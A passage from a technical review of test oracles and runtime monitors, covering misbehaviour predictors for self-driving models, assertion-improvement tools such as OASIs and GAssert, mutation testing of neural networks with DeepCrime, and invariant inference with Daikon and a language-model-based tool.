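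SelfOracle did much better than an input check from an earlier tool, DeepRoad, which predicted 33% of misbehaviours with a similar number of false alarms. In a separate analysis, SelfOracle could still predict misbehaviours about six seconds ahead. The researchers warn against reading too much into that result, because their altered tracks were somewhat anomalous nearly all the time. An alarm six seconds before a crash may have been a response to the rain in general rather than to anything that led to the crash.

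### New scenes and dangerous scenes

SelfOracle's errors come largely from using novelty as a proxy for danger. It gives low scores to states that resemble the training data, but safety depends on whether the car behaves correctly in its current state.

New scenes can trigger alarms even when they are harmless. SelfOracle raised 1,027 false alarms and 405 correct ones in the altered conditions at the 5% setting, so 72% of its alarms were not followed by a crash or a departure from the road. Some of these false alarms may still have been useful, for instance if the car was swerving, but this experiment did not measure driving quality.

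A system can also fail in familiar conditions. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, used driving models with deliberately inserted training faults. These models sometimes left the track even though the road was familiar and the weather was the usual sunshine. SelfOracle predicted 82% of these failures one second ahead, 49% two seconds ahead and 41% three seconds ahead. It probably did best at one second because a car that is about to leave the road has an unusual view of it, but one second leaves little time to react.

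### Looking inside the driving model

If a faulty model fails in familiar surroundings, the camera image alone may give little warning. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) monitors which parts of the image influence the steering. For each pixel, it calculates how much a small change would alter the steering angle. These values can fluctuate sharply, so it adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages the results into an attention map. In normal driving, the map is brightest along the edges of the lane, but before a failure more of the attention tends to fall on the background.

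ThirdEye reduces each map to a number in one of three ways: its average brightness, the average change since the previous frame, or the error of an autoencoder trained on normal maps. It then sets a threshold from normal driving, much as SelfOracle does. In tests with more than 350 failures, it predicted up to 98% of them, up to three seconds ahead.

Grewal and colleagues tried two ways to estimate the driving model's uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network several times on each image, with a different random selection of neurons switched off each time. A deep ensemble trains several copies of the network from different random starting points and runs them all on each image. In both cases, a wide spread of steering angles counts as high uncertainty.

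They compared these methods with SelfOracle and ThirdEye on 265 failures in extreme weather, in milder weather and with the faulty models. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of failures that the monitor predicted. The F3 score combines the two and gives recall more weight, because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. The figures are averages over warning times of one to three seconds.

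| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 | Recall, faulty models in sunshine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% | 57% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% | 95% |
| Dropout, 32 runs per image | 37% | 92% | 76% | 95% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94% | 93% |

The ensembles were clearly best, and they were also fast. An ensemble of five models took 2.5 milliseconds per image and one of fifty took 17.7, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. ThirdEye took about a hundred times as long as the ensembles, which makes it hard to use while driving. It also scored below SelfOracle overall, whereas Stocco and colleagues had found it better. The two studies defined the warning period differently, so which of these two monitors ranks higher seems to depend on the set-up.

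The ensembles' figures probably overstate their performance. Grewal and colleagues chose each monitor's best threshold using the same drives on which they report results. They describe counting false alarms on normal sunny drives, so an alarm about snow that the car handles well would not reduce a monitor's precision. The ensembles consisted of newly trained models scoring recordings from earlier work, so their disagreement reflects how difficult a scene was for networks of this kind, and apparently not the uncertainty of the faulty model that was driving. Networks trained on the same data can also agree on the same wrong answer, and the ensemble then gives no warning.

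### Combining novelty with danger

Some newer systems measure novelty and danger separately. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use a learned model of the car's surroundings to predict what will happen next. They calculate a danger score F and compare it with a threshold τ that depends on novelty:

```
F = β·c + (1 − β)·σ
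τ = τ_max − ρ·(τ_max − τ_min)
hand over control if F > τ
```

In these formulas c is the predicted probability of a safety violation, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and β sets their relative weight. The novelty ρ runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how badly the model has recently predicted the next state. A new scene lowers the threshold but does not trigger a handover unless there is also some predicted danger or uncertainty.

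In the snowy road example, ρ = 0.9 and c = 0.05. If the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.6 and β is 0.5, the threshold is 0.24. When the model's uncertainty σ is 0.1, the danger score is 0.075 and the car keeps driving. When σ is 0.6, the score is 0.325 and the car hands over control. Under Tonella's formula, confidence would be about 0.1 in both cases. The newer rule seems better for deciding when to interrupt a driver, but it depends on the predicted danger being accurate in the most unfamiliar scenes.

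Another approach is to run two monitors, one for novelty and one for correctness. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) fitted both to a Volkswagen ID.3 in *Connected Dependability Cage*. The correctness monitor works like Weyuker and Davis's pseudo-oracle, comparing what separate camera and laser perception systems detect in the area the car is about to enter. In a car park, the researchers put a poster of a car on a box in the vehicle's path. The camera system classified it as a truck, the laser system did not detect a vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. The test was a single staged demonstration, so it gives no error rates.

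### Monitors go out of date too

A monitor's threshold is itself fitted to what was normal when the data was collected, so a new camera or a software update can make it wrong.

In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026) measured this on an automated valet parking system at the University of Stuttgart. Four small robotic vehicles park themselves with the help of seven cloud services. To find faults, the detector checks each service's processor and memory use every second. A learned component chooses which of seven standard anomaly-detection methods to use for each service. Before the update, the detector's F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, was 0.69. No single method applied to all the services scored above 0.11.

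The researchers then installed a real software update that changed how the services schedule their work. Processor use in one service had stayed close to 45%, but after the update it often dropped to zero or rose almost to 100%. The detector's F1 score fell to 0.52. It was still applying the standard from before the update, although the developers intended the new behaviour.

Three statistical tests compared the new readings with earlier ones, checking respectively for a change in the average, a change in the distribution's shape, and unusual combinations of readings. The system raises an alarm only when all three find a difference, which happened about ten minutes after the update. The researchers then retrained the detector on a mixture of 60% new and 40% old data. Its F1 score recovered to 0.65 on the new data and was still 0.69 on the old.

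This is encouraging, but it is one update on one system, and the retraining used the true labels of faults that the researchers had injected. In practice, a human operator would have to provide these labels. The system treats every alarm as false unless the operator confirms it, so a genuine fault that the operator is too busy to review would train the detector to ignore similar faults. An automatic reset can cause a similar problem by widening a numerical bound to accept a bug.

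The statistical tests also can't reliably distinguish a harmless update from a serious fault. They detect that the readings have changed, but an update and a fault can change them in the same way.

### A monitor that searches for its own errors

A monitor can also have blind spots from the start because its training data is incomplete. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) presents a monitor that looks for these blind spots. It reads messages between the parts of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and estimates the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. It learns from simulated drives, in which collisions provide the correct labels.

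After training, EvoEye searches for scenarios that it judges badly. For each simulated drive it calculates its average prediction error:

```
error(drive) = average of |predicted risk − actual label|
```

The label is 1 if a collision followed within three seconds and 0 if not. EvoEye then picks an earlier drive at random. If the monitor's errors on similar drives are large or vary a lot, EvoEye usually makes a small change to that drive's scenario and runs it again. Otherwise it is more likely to choose a completely new scenario. After every 20 drives, it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors. This search targets the monitor's prediction errors rather than crashes, many of which the monitor may already predict well.

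EvoEye searched for six hours in each of two settings, a highway where other cars cut in and a junction without protected turns. With thresholds chosen for a false-alarm rate of 5%, its F1 score rose from 30.1% to 34.4% on the highway and from 67.8% to 71.5% at the junction. Random sampling for the same time produced F1 scores of 30.0% on the highway and 69.3% at the junction.

These gains are modest. The improvement was larger on the dangerous moments that the original monitor had missed. The retrained monitor detected 31% of these on the highway and 48% at the junction, but only about a quarter of all the highway moments it marked as dangerous came within three seconds of a collision.

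Cheng and colleagues applied the same treatment to an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle but reading Apollo's messages instead of camera images. Its F1 score fell from 7.5% to 6.6% on the highway and rose from 27.2% to 28.7% at the junction. A likely reason for these small changes is that the autoencoder trains only on collision-free driving, so new examples of collisions add little.

The experiment shows that a monitor can fill gaps in its training data. The driving software and the range of scenarios stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the monitor would keep up with a changing system.

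### What an alarm leaves open

None of these monitors can determine which behaviour would be right. At roadworks, SelfOracle might give a high score because it has never processed an image with cones in it, but the score would not show whether the car should follow the cones or the painted lane. The usual responses, stopping or handing over control, can be chosen without answering this question, but they are not always safe. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway, for example, can be deadly.

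The absence of an alarm does not prove correct behaviour either. In another test by Aslam and colleagues, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The novelty monitor's training data did not include this posture, so the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. After the researchers retrained the perception system on the recording, it recognised the person as a pedestrian and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. A novelty monitor should work this way, but the car's safety then depended on its ordinary driving software braking for the pedestrian, which the monitor does not check.

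EvoEye avoids part of the problem because collisions are easy to define and a simulator can detect them. It would learn nothing from a car that drives along a closed lane without a collision, unless someone first labelled that behaviour as wrong.

PRECRIME generates more tests after an alarm, but every test needs an oracle. Suppose a monitor correctly flags the roadworks and a generator produces a thousand test scenes there, all with the old check "stay within the marked lane". The extra tests would only add more wrong verdicts until somebody corrected the check.

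## Finding the false alarms and missed faults of an existing assertion

OASIs, the tool behind the subtraction and maximum examples, finds where assertions in Java programs go wrong. It first searches for an input that makes the assertion raise a false alarm. If it finds none, it searches for a fault that the assertion misses. A developer uses the result to change the assertion and then runs the tool again.

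### Searching for a false alarm

Test generators can already search for an input that sends a program down a chosen branch. To make use of this, OASIs turns the assertion into a branch. It negates the assertion's condition and puts it in an `if` statement that does nothing:

```
result = x - y
if not (result != x): pass     # was: assert result != x
return result
```

Any input that enters this branch would have made the original assertion fail.

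OASIs runs the search with a modified version of EvoSuite, a program that generates tests for Java code. EvoSuite starts with random tests, keeps those that come closest to the target, then changes and recombines them. To enter the branch here, `result` must equal x, so a test's distance from the target is |(x − y) − x|, or |y|. A test with y = 12 is better than one with y = 400, and the search moves towards y = 0. The search stops after 60 seconds by default. For this routine, it found the case described earlier, x = 1057 and y = 0.

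The search can find errors that other methods miss. Daikon is a tool that records a program's runs and proposes conditions that held in all of them. An earlier study checked 324 of Daikon's conditions for three small Java classes by running 100,000 random tests, then running a second random tester for 24 hours, and then examining the surviving conditions by hand. It concluded that 73 were wrong. When Jahangirova and colleagues ran OASIs on the same conditions, it found 60 more wrong ones. The earlier study had used its list to measure how well people recognise wrong conditions, so it probably marked some participants' correct answers as wrong.

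### Searching for a missed fault

To find missed faults, OASIs uses mutation testing. Like FASER, it inserts small faults into the program, and each changed version is called a mutant. A test kills a mutant if it exposes the change. The mutation score here is the share of mutants that the tests and their oracle kill.

Small artificial faults, called mutants, are informative only if they can stand in for real ones. The usual justification dates from 1978 and assumes that programmers mostly write nearly correct code and that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors also catch more complex ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites strong evidence for this in conventional software, including a study at Google in which tests that detected mutants also detected real bugs.

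OASIs looks for a mutant and a test that together meet three conditions:

1. The test can tell the mutant from the original program.
2. Every assertion in the program gives the same verdict in both versions.
3. At least one variable visible at the assertion has a different value in the two versions.

The earlier mutant of the maximum routine, which sets max to −a when a is the larger number, shows how this works. Most inputs don't reveal the weakness of the assertion that max is at least a and at least b. With a = 3 and b = 1, the mutant returns −3 and the assertion rejects it. The mutant gets past the assertion only when a is negative and at least as large as b, and the search found such a case:

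| Version | a | b | max | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −110 | −1 | true |
| Mutant | −1 | −110 | 1 | true |

The value of max has changed but the verdict has not. OASIs reports the test, the mutation and both values of max, and the developer can then see what the assertion overlooks. The corrected version is:

```
assert max >= a and max >= b and (max == a or max == b)
```

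As long as the program leaves a and b alone, no wrong value of max can now pass.

The third condition excludes changes that have no effect. Replacing `a >= b` with `a > b` in this routine changes which branch runs only when the two numbers are equal, and then both branches give the same answer, so no assertion could detect that mutant.

The condition also excludes some real faults. An assertion can't catch an error if it can't access the wrong value or if other code overwrites that value before the assertion runs. Jahangirova (2017), in *Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, calls this failed error propagation. Rewriting the assertion doesn't help, so the developer has to move it or add another one inside the routine.

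### Expected values that change with the fault

Some missed faults stay hidden however many inputs a tester tries. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes one in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly an oval holding pattern, and a check requires the oval's width to be within 6% of the expected width. An inserted fault changed a speed from 230 to 200 knots. The turn radius is proportional to the square of the speed, so the oval shrank to (200/230)², or 76%, of its proper width. The check still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function, at the same wrong speed.

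This fits the conditions that OASIs uses, since a visible value changes and the verdict does not. But the cause is the source of the expected value, so adding more conditions of the same kind would not help. Canedo rewrote the check to take that value from the published flight procedure, and it caught 8 more of 46 mutants. This result comes from one check in one system, and the same person wrote the simulator's tests and the study. The problem is still a general one. For example, a lane check has the same weakness if it takes the lane's position from the car's own camera software.

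### Is the program wrong, or the assertion?

OASIs treats the program's behavior as correct when it reports a false alarm, but sometimes the assertion is right and the program has a bug. Suppose the assertion for the faulty maximum routine, which always returns a, requires max to be at least a and at least b. OASIs could find the input a = 3 and b = 8, for which the routine returns 3, and report a false alarm. A developer who trusted the report would delete the requirement that max is at least b, and the assertion would then accept the bug. To avoid this, the developer has to know that the routine is meant to return the larger number, and that information is not in the code or the test.

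For this reason, Jahangirova and colleagues leave every change to a person. They also describe two problems that did not occur in their experiments and that they expect to be extremely rare. First, the program and the assertion may contain the same mistake, in which case the assertion can reject a mutant that behaves correctly. Second, a mutant may accidentally repair a fault in the program, so that an apparent missed fault is really a bug in the original program.

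Researchers have also trained language models to predict whether a test should pass, but these models are a doubtful substitute for a person, particularly in new settings. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) finds that such models can perform well overall but still be weak at detecting cases that should fail, especially in projects they were not trained on.

The repair loop also assumes that the person knows the intended behavior. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) acknowledges that engineers may disagree about the right result. For practical purposes, it assumes that they agree, and it suggests leaving the decision to the engineer who wrote the code change. However, that engineer may not know the right result either.

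Suppose a tool like OASIs for cars reported a run through roadworks in which the car leaves the marked lane. If everyone agrees that traffic must follow the cones, the assertion is wrong and someone can correct it. But if the wind has scattered half the cones, the engineers may disagree about where the car should go. The state is then neither a false alarm nor a missed fault, because nobody has decided whether it belongs to the set E. Changing the assertion would mean making a new rule for the car. Until someone with the authority to make that rule has decided, it is safer for the assertion to return no verdict in such states than to treat whatever the car did as correct.

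### How much the assertions improved

Jahangirova and colleagues first tried the loop on Java code with three kinds of starting assertion. Some code had no assertions, so that only a crash or an error message could reveal a fault. Some had conditions inferred by Daikon, and some had conditions that developers had written by hand. The table gives the average mutation scores:

| Starting assertions | Software | Before | After |
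|---|---|---|---|
| None | Commons Math | 16% | 97.6% |
| None | Commons Collections | 8.3% | 98.4% |
| Inferred | Commons Lang | 60.5% | 98.8% |
| Inferred | Commons Math | 50.2% | 95.8% |
| Hand-written | JavaFE | 78.8% | 100% |
| Hand-written | Logging | 81.5% | 100% |
| All | | 50.1% | 98.4% |

Even the hand-written assertions missed about a fifth of the inserted faults. After one to three rounds, OASIs could usually find no more errors in an assertion. The work also exposed four real bugs in Commons Math, a widely used mathematics library, and its developers fixed them.

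A final score near 100% is less surprising given that the person in the loop was the first author, who kept strengthening each assertion until the tool found no more problems. When Terragni and colleagues later automated the repairs in GAssert, they used one mutation tool to improve the assertions and a different one to measure the result, which is a fairer test. The starting scores don't have this problem and are good evidence that ordinary assertions miss many faults.

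### How well people find and fix the errors

To find out whether developers need such a tool, Jahangirova and colleagues asked 33 master's students and 6 professional developers to judge assertions by reading the code. Each person received six assertions from two small classes and decided whether each one raised false alarms, missed faults or did neither.

Only 29% of the 234 answers were correct, 49% were wrong, and the rest were "I don't know". Excluding the "I don't know" answers, 37% were correct, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Professionals answered correctly more often than students (47%, or 17 of 36 answers, against 25%). The most common mistake was approving an assertion that missed faults.

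The participants did not know the code and had only 30 to 45 minutes, so a program's own developers would probably do better. But the task was easier than real work in one respect, because the researchers told participants to treat the program's current behaviour as correct. They did this because judging that behaviour against the intended behaviour would have been too difficult for people who had not written the program.

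In the second study, 29 new participants, who were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and freelancers, tried to repair two assertions in a small stack class. All of them knew which kind of error each assertion had. Fifteen used OASIs and fourteen did not.

| Final assertions | Without OASIs (28) | With OASIs (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 21% | 67% |
| Partly correct | 43% | 33% |
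| Neither | 36% | 0% |

The paper's abstract reverses the two figures for the OASIs group, giving 33% full and 67% partial correctness. The individual results add up to the figures in the table.

The difference between partial and full correctness is clearest in the second assertion. It belonged to a routine that removes the top item of a stack, and it checked only that the item's old place was empty. Most people worked out that it should also check that the stack had become one item shorter, which brought the mutation score to 92%. A fully correct assertion must also check that the remaining items are unchanged. Five of the 15 people who had OASIs wrote such an assertion, and nobody without it did. Five of the other ten had a version of OASIs that stopped at partial correctness to save time, so the tool might have done better with longer sessions.

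Repairs often introduced new errors. Nine of the people using OASIs created a false alarm in the second assertion while trying to make it stricter. Three of them still had a false alarm at the end, although the table lists their assertions as partly correct.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the tool. The researchers used OASIs as the standard for judging the final assertions, and one group could consult it as often as they liked while the other had to decide for themselves when to stop. I still think the benefit is real, because people working without the tool left more than a third of the assertions unimproved or worse and had no way of noticing.

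### Inserting faults into a neural network

OASIs needs a program whose source code determines its behaviour. A neural network's source code is mostly a list of calls to a software library, and the network's behaviour comes largely from its training data and settings. Changing a plus to a minus in that code therefore reveals little about how the trained network might fail.

*DeepMutation* (2018) put faults into the training data, the training program or the finished network. Its successor, DeepMutation++, alters the finished network, for example by adding noise to some of its weights (the numbers it learned in training). These changes take little computation, but they are artificial, since developers don't normally make mistakes of that kind.

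*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) derives 35 kinds of mutation from three studies of real faults in deep learning and implements 24 of them in a tool of the same name. The tool can mislabel some training examples, delete part of the data or add noise to it. It can also change settings such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or how the network's weights are initialised. It makes all these changes before training and does not alter the trained weights.

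Because training is partly random, DeepCrime trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and compares their accuracy on the test set. It counts the mutant as killed only if the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05) and at least half a standard deviation.

Many mutations come in different strengths, and a good test set should detect weak ones. DeepCrime uses the training data as the benchmark, because a network is most sensitive to the examples it learned from:

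```
mutation score = (versions that both the test set and training set kill)
                 / (versions that the training set kills)
```

Suppose the training set can detect the loss of 5% or more of the data, while the test set can detect only a loss of 25% or more. If the tool can delete up to 99% of the data, the score is (0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.05), or 79%. The overall score is the average over all kinds of mutation.

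Applying DeepCrime to five systems took 13,400 training runs. Most mutations had a detectable effect on the networks without making them fail on nearly every input. Two kinds, removing the validation data and changing the dropout rate, never had a detectable effect.

They then built deliberately weak test sets for four of the systems. For the two classifiers, they kept only the inputs on which the network was completely confident, which removed the difficult cases. A useful mutation score should fall sharply on weak test sets like these.

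| System | DeepCrime, weak → full test set | DeepMutation++, weak → full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12% → 100% | 5.1% → 5.9% |
| Speaker recognition | 47% → 85% | 6.2% → 8.5% |
| Self-driving car | 0% → 77% | 19.1% → 19.8% |
| Direction of gaze | 62% → 93% | 27.7% → 33.4% |

The two tools define the score differently, so only the changes in score are comparable, and DeepCrime's were much larger. A developer could use DeepCrime's score to find out that a test set lacks difficult cases, and *DeepMetis* (2021) adds new inputs to fill that gap.

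Mutants made before training are also more realistic than those made by altering a finished network, though still not very realistic. Ahmed and colleagues compared both kinds with 86 real bugs and measured how often an input that exposes the mutant also exposes the bug. Mutants made before training had the higher rate for 56 of the bugs, but even the best kinds of mutation typically reached only about 60%. One reason may be that DeepCrime makes a single change per mutant, while real faults often combine several, as *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out. Altering a finished network is roughly 60 to 150 times faster, so researchers are still trying to improve that approach, most recently in *TensorMutation* (2026).

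DeepCrime evaluates the inputs in a test set and assumes their labels are correct, which is a more basic limitation when the goal is to find errors in an oracle. If some labels are out of date, it measures accuracy against the wrong answers and gives no warning. It has no equivalent of OASIs's search for false alarms.

### Driving checks that failed on a second model

Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2020), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, came closer to testing the oracle of a learned system. They wanted a check that could detect poor driving before the car crashed or left its lane. They collected 126 measures of driving quality from research on human drivers, applied 26 of them to simulated drives, and compared the results with ratings from 63 people who had watched videos of the drives. All but one of the 26 measures matched the ratings on at least one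 track.

The check divides the track into sectors and accepts a sector if every chosen measure stays below its limit:

```
accept sector s  if  m1(s) ≤ t1 and m2(s) ≤ t2 and ... and mn(s) ≤ tn
```

To rule out false alarms on a car that drives well, each limit t can be the highest value that this car reached in any sector. The researchers also let a solver choose stricter limits that allowed a few false alarms and caught more mutants. They set the limits with a driving model called DAVE-2 and its mutants, and then applied them to another model, Chauffeur, on the same track. These are some of the results:

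| Measures in the check | False alarms allowed on DAVE-2 | False alarms on Chauffeur | Chauffeur mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 28 sectors | 2 of 28 | 33 of 33 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 of 28 | 33 of 33 |
| 7 | 0 | 11 of 28 | 33 of 33 |
| 7 | 1 of 28 | 0 | 24 of 33 |

With four to seven measures, limits that gave no false alarms on DAVE-2 gave them in 25% to 39% of sectors on Chauffeur, even though Chauffeur was driving acceptably. Using the highest observed value as a bound causes this problem, which FLEX avoided by estimating the tail of the distribution. The perfect detection rates in those rows mean little, because a mutant counts as caught if it triggers an alarm in a single sector, and a check that rejects a quarter of normal driving will nearly always raise at least one alarm.

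The two-measure check did well, and so did the last one if some missed mutants are tolerable. But a developer who had only the DAVE-2 results would not have known to choose either of them over a check with no false alarms. The experiment changed only the driving model, not the track or the intended behaviour, so it probably understates what happens when a car enters a new environment.

### Searching in a new context

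Nobody seems to have published a method for finding the errors that an assertion develops in a specific new context. PRECRIME's publications include OASIs, GAssert, DeepCrime and a method for generating drone tests close to real flights, but none has a title about this problem.

Such a search would need a description of the inputs that can occur in the new context. OASIs considers every input that the code accepts, so it reports y = 0 for the subtraction routine whether or not any caller passes zero. For a small routine, a developer could record the values that callers pass, or write a condition such as "y is never negative". For a car at roadworks, the search would need a simulator with cones, diverted traffic and realistic sensor errors, and a generator that varies them without creating impossible scenes. The search will miss errors that matter if the description is too narrow, and waste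 developers' time on errors that can't occur if it is too broad.

It would also need a standard of correctness other than the program's current behaviour. At the invented roadworks, the lane check accepts the car when it drives into the closed part of the road. Suppose a mutation makes the car follow the cones. The check rejects this mutant, so a mutation tool counts it as killed and raises the check's score, even though the mutant is the only version that drives correctly.

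Here the program and the assertion share a mistake. This may well be extremely rare in a mathematics library, but I expect it to be common in a new context, because the developers built the car and its check on the same outdated assumption about lanes. A person would first have to judge which of a sample of the car's runs in the new context are correct, and the search could then use only those for comparison.

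Speed also matters if the search starts after an alarm from a running system. OASIs took about four and a half minutes on average to report that an assertion had no detectable errors, which is fast enough for a loop that mostly helps later cars. DeepCrime trains each mutant 20 times, so its mutants would have to be prepared in advance. Altering the already trained network instead is quick but produces less realistic faults.

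## Inferring new properties to check

After a developer finds the errors in an assertion, someone has to write a better condition. Some tools propose conditions from recordings of a program's behavior. This works well if the program mostly behaves as intended and its inputs stay much the same, but neither is certain in a new context.

### Conditions from recorded runs

Daikon, which supplied many of the assertions that OASIs tested, is the best-known tool of this kind. *Proving or Disproving likely Invariants with Constraint Reasoning* divides its work into four steps:

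1. Daikon adds code to the program that records the values of chosen variables.
2. A developer runs a set of tests on the modified program.
3. Daikon generates every condition that its templates allow for variables it can compare.
4. It checks these conditions against the recorded values, discards any that were ever false and reports the rest.

*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a version of Daikon with 75 kinds of condition, including x ≤ y, "x lies between a and b" and "this list is sorted".

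Suppose a self-driving car records these values in ordinary traffic:

| Moment | Speed limit (km/h) | Speed (km/h) | Distance from lane centre (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 47 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 80 | 76 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 30 | 28 | 0.4 |

The candidate `speed < limit` holds at moment 1 but fails at moment 2, so Daikon would discard it. Both `speed <= limit` and `distance <= 0.4` hold in every row. Then the car reaches the roadworks and follows the cones at 35 km/h, 2.9 metres from the centre of the old lane. The speed condition still holds, but the distance condition raises a false alarm. Nothing in the four rows shows that the speed condition is a traffic rule while the distance condition just happened to hold on the roads where the car was driving.

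Daikon tries to filter out coincidences by estimating how likely a condition is to hold by chance on random values, and reporting it only if that probability is below a user-set limit. A condition that is true of half of all random values has a 1 in 16 chance of holding in all of four observations, and about a one in a million chance of holding in all of twenty. This protects against small samples but not against one-sided ones. A million more moments in ordinary traffic, none containing a cone, might widen the distance limit slightly, but they would also make the condition look more certain.

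In a real example from Ernst and colleagues, Daikon reported that a stack with a fixed maximum size never contains an empty reference, one that points to no object. The code allows empty references, but the tests had never added one. Ernst and colleagues consider such a report useful because it reveals a gap in the tests. Similarly, the condition x > 0 may mean that no test used zero or a negative number.

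An inferred condition therefore describes the old context as well as the program. A developer could run Daikon in both contexts and compare the two lists of conditions. A condition that appears only in the old list may be an accident of that context or a requirement that the program now violates, so somebody has to judge each case. Researchers have used this kind of difference to find bugs.

Separating the conditions that are valid in general from those that aren't could be a lot of work. In *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026) asked two reviewers whether each of 50 conditions Daikon had inferred from six large open-source Java projects was valid in general. The reviewers did not know which tool had produced the conditions. After a third person settled the disagreements, 38 of the 50 (76%) were judged true only of the recorded runs. The 2007 paper had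 reported that a verification tool could prove over 95% of Daikon's conditions for some Java programs. The two studies used different programs and standards, so neither figure reliably predicts how Daikon will do on another project.

### Conditions that a language model proposes

Arvan and colleagues built Oca, a tool that replaces Daikon's templates with a language model. The model reads the code and proposes up to five conditions for the start and end of each routine. Oca then runs the project's tests and discards every condition that fails, much as Daikon does.

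One routine in Spring, a widely used Java framework, converts a collection of objects to another type. If the collection already has a suitable type, the routine should return it unchanged. Oca inferred this rule:

```
not sourceType.isAssignableTo(targetType) or result == source
```

Daikon reported only that the routine does not change one particular field. It could not have found the rule, because the rule calls Spring's `isAssignableTo`, and Daikon's templates cannot include calls to a project's own routines. On average, 28% of Oca's conditions contained such a call.

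Running conditions written by a language model carries some risk because they can call any code in the project. A condition might change the program's data or never finish. Oca disables conditions that make a passing test fail or hang the program, but it can't detect a change to the data that doesn't make any test fail.

In the blind review, 9 of Oca's 50 conditions (18%) were not valid in general. The context given to the model probably helped. Arvan and colleagues compared several kinds of context and chose the documentation and structure of the surrounding class, which produced the most conditions that held in the tests. When given examples of recorded inputs and outputs instead, the model sometimes proposed conditions about those particular values, as Daikon does.

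They also tested whether inferred conditions can reveal faults. For each of 25 real bugs, they inferred conditions from the faulty program, leaving out the tests that expose the bug. Then they ran those tests and looked for conditions that failed on the faulty version but held on the repaired one. Oca exposed 9 of the bugs and Daikon 4.

Both tools caught a bug in a routine that computes a sum of squared errors, which can't be negative. In every recorded run the result was at least zero, so both inferred `result >= 0`. For one unusual input, rounding errors produced about −0.000000000000007, and the condition failed. So a condition can expose a fault in the program it was inferred from, as long as the recorded runs did not trigger the fault. If they had, both tools would have discarded the condition. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is well behind current ones, so this method can probably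 do better than 9 out of 25 now.

### Evolving a stricter assertion

Daikon chooses from a list of candidates and makes no attempt to find out which faults they would catch. GAssert starts with an assertion, which may come from Daikon or from a developer, and searches for a better one. Terragni, Jahangirova and colleagues (2021), in *GAssert*, explain it with `floor`, a routine in the Commons Math library that rounds a number x down. The starting assertion is below, where y is a whole number that the routine computes along the way:

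```
assert y == result and x > result
```

The assertion can reject a correct result and accept a faulty one. When x is 3, the correct result is 3, but the assertion fails because 3 is not greater than 3. If a fault sets both y and the result to −5 when x is 0.4, the assertion passes because 0.4 is greater than −5.

GAssert collects correct states by running tests on the original program and incorrect ones by running them on mutants. It then evolves two populations of assertions in parallel, selecting one mainly for few false alarms and the other mainly for few missed faults. It uses the other error count and the assertion's length only to break ties.

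Either population on its own could drift towards a useless assertion that accepts everything or rejects everything, so the two exchange their best members at regular intervals. GAssert can then combine strict assertions from one population with lenient ones from the other.

New assertions come from joining parts of two existing ones and from small random changes. In the `floor` example, GAssert could join the starting assertion to another candidate, `x < result + 1`, and then change `>` to `>=`:

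```
assert y == result and x >= result and x < result + 1
```

Because y is a whole number, only one result can pass for any given x. OASIs then searches the new assertion for remaining errors. If it finds any, GAssert adds the states that revealed them to its collection and starts again, for up to 90 minutes by default. GAssert returns the assertion that misses the fewest faults among those with no false alarms.

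Terragni and colleagues applied GAssert to Daikon's assertions for 34 methods from seven Java projects. The improved assertions raised no false alarms and missed 40% fewer faults on average. On new tests and mutants, their mutation score was 34% higher. GAssert also outperformed a version of itself with unguided search, but only on half of the methods.

The researchers then compared GAssert's assertions with ones that 102 developers had improved by hand. GAssert's mutation score always equalled the developers' average, and 10% of the developers' assertions scored lower than GAssert's. GAssert therefore saves developers' time, but its assertions are not clearly better than theirs.

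All 34 methods were ordinary Java code, not learned systems. GAssert's conditions are about numbers and true-or-false values, so they could describe a car's speed but not whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. The mutants are versions of the code with changed lines, which would reveal little about a neural network. *EvoSpex* (2021) uses a similar evolutionary search for conditions that must hold when a routine ends, and its conditions can also be more complex than Daikon's.

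Like OASIs, GAssert treats the original program as correct. If `floor` had a bug and rounded −2.5 to −2, the condition `x >= result` would seem to raise a false alarm, and the search would reject the condition that catches the bug.

### Relations between several runs

A tester who doesn't know the right output can still check how two outputs should be related. For example, sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so a tester can check a sine routine at x = 1.234 without knowing that the right answer is about 0.944. The tester runs the routine at both 1.234 and π − 1.234 (about 1.908) and compares the results. If they differ by more than a rounding error, at least one is wrong.

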